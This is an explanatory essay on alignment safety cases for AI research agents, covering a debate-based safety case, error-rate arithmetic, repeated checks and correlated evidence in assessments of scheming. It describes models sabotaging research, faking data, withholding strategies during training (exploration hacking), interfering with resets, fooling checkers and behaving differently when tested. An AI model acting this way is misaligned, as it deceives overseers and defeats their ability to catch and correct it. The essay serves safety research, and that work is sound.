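A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what one might look like for a model trained by debate and identifies the parts that nobody can yet support.

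Their hypothetical model is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on research that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger considered is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking data. Malicious code and escape from the data centre would need separate arguments.

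The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε, while the model is in use.
4. The model can't cause unacceptable harm at an error rate of ε.

Nobody can verify the second claim by checking the answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical process, far too large to run, that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about every branch. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that the process is usually right even if its inputs change slightly.

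Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out over training, but systematic ones would remain. The judge in their sketch is also a model that imitates people, and it could imitate them badly or deliberately misrepresent them. They limit the model to questions about AI research partly because they expect people to be less biased on these than on moral questions. But Irving's worry about people's optimism over new safety schemes applies to questions about AI research as well. A dishonest debater could also change the meaning of a word between two subclaims, and a judge that sees only one of them wouldn't notice.

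For the third claim, every answer and action goes through debate, and developers retrain the model at regular intervals with the same rewards as before. This helps when the model meets new kinds of work. It doesn't help with wrong actions that the judge approves, because retraining rewards those too. Buhl and colleagues give a version of Christiano's limit that includes them:

ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If k is 100 and ε′ is 1%, it exceeds the first term after 100 million decisions, again ignoring constants. From then on, most of the permitted loss comes from errors in the training signal, which more training on that signal won't remove.

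The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause unacceptable harm. Nobody knows where the errors are, so the sketch assumes that each one does as much damage as possible. This is a sensible precaution, but Z is still an estimate by people trying to imagine what a more capable model could do. Z could also fall over time, because continued training may teach the model to do more damage with each action.

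Developers give final papers an extra check. They train a version of the model to look for untrue claims, then have it debate each paper several times. They use a paper only if it passes every time. This check might still miss a misleading paper that contains no false statements.

### Strategies the model never tried

The largest gap in the safety case is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy because success would reinforce it. A debater might withhold a strong counterargument throughout training to keep people from learning about it. Its reward would then level off, and training would appear to have finished.

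Developers would need an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration could bring. They also suggest continuing to train one debater while the other stays fixed, to see whether the fixed debater's reward falls. They don't know how to get a robust guarantee from any of these ideas, and they expect researchers to need new ways to examine a model's internal workings.

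They see checking whether a model is passing up reward as easier than detecting hidden motives, because the question is relatively precise. But the answer is useful only if the reward is mostly right, because a model that thoroughly explores a flawed reward will find more of the judge's mistakes.

The argument is also missing several other parts. Buhl and colleagues have no evidence yet that small errors leave the conclusions of the full debate unchanged, and they don't know whether ordinary training would find the best strategies in a reasonable time. They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Prover-estimator debate, which they hoped would prevent obfuscated arguments, has since been published with a proof, but the proof doesn't resolve either question.

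The safety case also doesn't extend to high-stakes work, where developers can't wait for a mistake and then retrain. One suggestion is to have the model propose many actions, which are checked before it takes any. Buhl and colleagues also hope the worst errors may be the ones people are most likely to notice. That is plausible for accidents, but a model trying to cause harm would look for serious errors that people miss.

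### A run of 1,000 actions

Suppose a model takes 1,000 actions in each run, errs on 1% of them on average, and needs 30 bad actions to cause serious harm. An average run contains ten errors, but the chance that a run reaches 30 depends on how the errors are spread across runs.

| How the errors are spread | Runs with at least 30 errors |
|---|---|
| Independently across all actions | About 1 in 5 million |
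| All together, so that 1% of runs contain nothing but errors | 1% |
| At a rate of 5.5% in one run out of ten, and 0.5% in the others | About 10% |
| Exactly 30 in a third of runs, and none in the others | 33% |

The average is the same in every row, but the third row is ten times as dangerous as the second because more of its errors help make a run harmful. The third row could describe a model that struggles with one research topic. The last row is the worst possible case for a 1% average, since every harmful run contains at least 30 errors.

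A model that chose where to err could produce the last row deliberately, or behave perfectly until the run that mattered most. The average therefore can't show whether such a model would cause harm. A 1% limit on every run would rule out harm, because it would allow only ten errors, but measuring the average doesn't establish that limit.

Even a limit on the errors in every run works only if the runs are isolated. If harm can build up across runs, three runs with ten errors each are enough to cause it. The developers in the AISI sketch therefore reset the data centre, though Buhl and colleagues warn that the model might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

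A small mistake in the estimated error rate can also greatly change the estimated chance of harm. If errors are independent, raising the true rate from 1% to 2% increases the chance of harm from about one in five million to about one in 50. A test that finds three errors in 300 actions gives an estimate of 1% but can't rule out a true rate of 2.5%, at which the chance of harm would be about 18%.

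Developers also have to define what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question. If each of the 1,000 actions consists of ten steps and the 1% error rate applies to steps, an average run contains 100 errors. If 30 bad steps were enough to reach the limit, that run would far exceed it.

Now suppose one bad action is enough. If errors are independent and occur on 1% of actions, the chance of at least one in 1,000 actions is 99.996%. Clustering would help here, because if all the errors fell in 1% of runs, the other 99% would be safe. To keep the chance below 1% with independent errors, the model would have to err on no more than about one action in 100,000, and confirming that would take about 300,000 test actions without an error.

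### Three checks of the same paper

Repeated checks raise the same problem. Suppose a checker approves 10% of flawed papers, and developers use a paper only if it passes three times.

| What causes the checker's misses | Flawed papers that pass all three checks |
|---|---|
| Chance, independently each time | 0.1% |
| 4% of flawed papers always fool it, and its other misses are random | 4% |
| The same 10% of flawed papers fool it every time | 10% |
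| The overseen model has learned to write papers that always fool it | Up to 100% |

Repeated debates may explore different parts of an argument, so some of their misses could be independent. But if the judge in every debate has the same misconception, a flaw that relies on it could pass them all.

Requiring three approvals also means rejecting more sound papers. If the checker rejects 10% of sound papers at random, three checks will reject 27% of them. Developers could lose those papers and gain almost no protection.

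They can find out by giving the checker a set of papers with known flaws and counting how many pass all three times. Out of 1,000 such papers, about one should pass if the misses are independent, and about 40 in the second case. This is much better than measuring a single check and assuming that three checks reduce a 10% miss rate to 0.1%. For the last row, the test papers would have to come from a model trained to get past the checker.

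### Correlated evidence in an overall assessment

A developer eventually has to combine many results into one judgement about whether a model is safe, which Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. In their paper, it is an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that AI agents could produce a badly overconfident assessment even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

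Optimisation removes the errors reviewers can see. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors, and reviewers would catch 80. Training on their feedback might eliminate those 80 and leave the other 20. The research has improved a lot, but the reviewers now catch none of its remaining errors. If they assumed they still caught 80% of errors, a review that found nothing would falsely reassure them.

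Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Agents can also write far more papers than people can review carefully.

The other part of the problem arises even if each paper is sound on its own. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose someone initially puts the probability that the model is scheming at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. Treating the ten results as independent multiplies the odds against scheming by 2^10, or 1,024, which reduces the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

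Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce the same favourable results as an honest one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, roughly 90 times the earlier figure. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely change that probability.

Correlations can come from agents with the same training, reviewers with the same biases, or studies with the same methods. Some are easy to spot, such as one between two papers that use the same technique. Others involve a whole group of papers even though no two of them seem related. Correlations can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

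A developer could reduce the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. They also point to Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers can use to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Existing oversight protocols such as debate don't solve the problem, because they assume that combining the answers to subquestions is straightforward.

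### Replies to the argument

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is more hopeful about empirical alignment research, arguing that it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues respond to this general line of thought by pointing out that scientists' individual judgements have often been poor. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Science still progressed because people could test an idea, find it was wrong and try again.

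That may not work here because, as Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) explains, trying something and observing the outcome is itself dangerous for some safety questions. Anthropic's automated researchers worked only on failures with public benchmarks, and Anthropic lists scalable oversight among the tasks that are harder to supervise.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought Bowkis and colleagues overstated the danger of overconfidence. The commenter expected people to know that AI-generated research contains errors and to trust it less, so millions of AI-generated papers might count for only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity.

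Sceptical readers may discount each paper, but that isn't enough. Suppose a reader treats each of the ten papers as only 1.2 times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is, instead of twice as likely. The reader would then put the probability of scheming at 14%, which is more cautious than the 9% above. But after 100 papers, the same reader would put it below one in 80 million. The reader has to limit how much the papers can count for as a group, and that requires some idea of what they share.

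Another commenter compared the problem to the formulas that banks used to price bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated the correlations in those formulas from a period when house prices only rose. Each model seemed right under those conditions, but the overall position failed when conditions changed. The commenter doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because all of it came from the same narrow view of the problem.

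An engineer who verifies physical AI systems thought that part of the problem was easier than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests covered and keep looking for missing ones. The engineer accepted that this approach does nothing about correlated evidence and can't prove that the list is complete. The approach also helps less if the model behaves differently because someone is testing it.

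### Before a training run begins

The AISI safety case gets its error limit from training, so it can't show that the training run is safe to start. A model that can use tools could cause harm before training ends. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached systems outside the company during one of OpenAI's cyber tests, and OpenAI responded by restricting what models can connect to and do while researchers work on them.

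Nobody can measure a model's error rate before a run like this produces it, so developers have to rely on tests of earlier models and on limits to what the new model can access. If the new model could do irreversible damage in a few actions, training is already a high-stakes setting, and a low average error rate in earlier models would be weak evidence that the run is safe.

### What to ask about a claimed error rate

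The order matters, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. How many errors would it take to cause serious harm? If the answer is one, an average rate of 1% is no reassurance.
2. What counts as one error? The rate and the harm estimate should use the same unit, whether that is a step, an action or a whole run.
3. Is it the share of all verdicts that are wrong, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, or the share of accepted outputs that are wrong? These can differ enormously.
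4. Where did the reference answers come from? If their authors share the judge's misconceptions, the true rate is higher.
5. Which outputs did the test use? They should come from the current model, on the kind of work it will do.
6. How many wrong outputs did the judge see, and what is the highest rate consistent with the result? Use that upper limit in the harm calculation, along with the best estimate.
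7. Do the errors occur together? Ask for the spread across runs and for the share of flawed outputs that pass every check.
8. What happened to the rate when someone optimised against the judge? A rate measured only before training may say little about the trained model.
9. Could the model have held back during training or testing? Without evidence on this, good results may show only what it chose to reveal.
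10. How soon would anyone notice that the rate had risen, and could they still undo the damage? If they couldn't, continued training is no safeguard.
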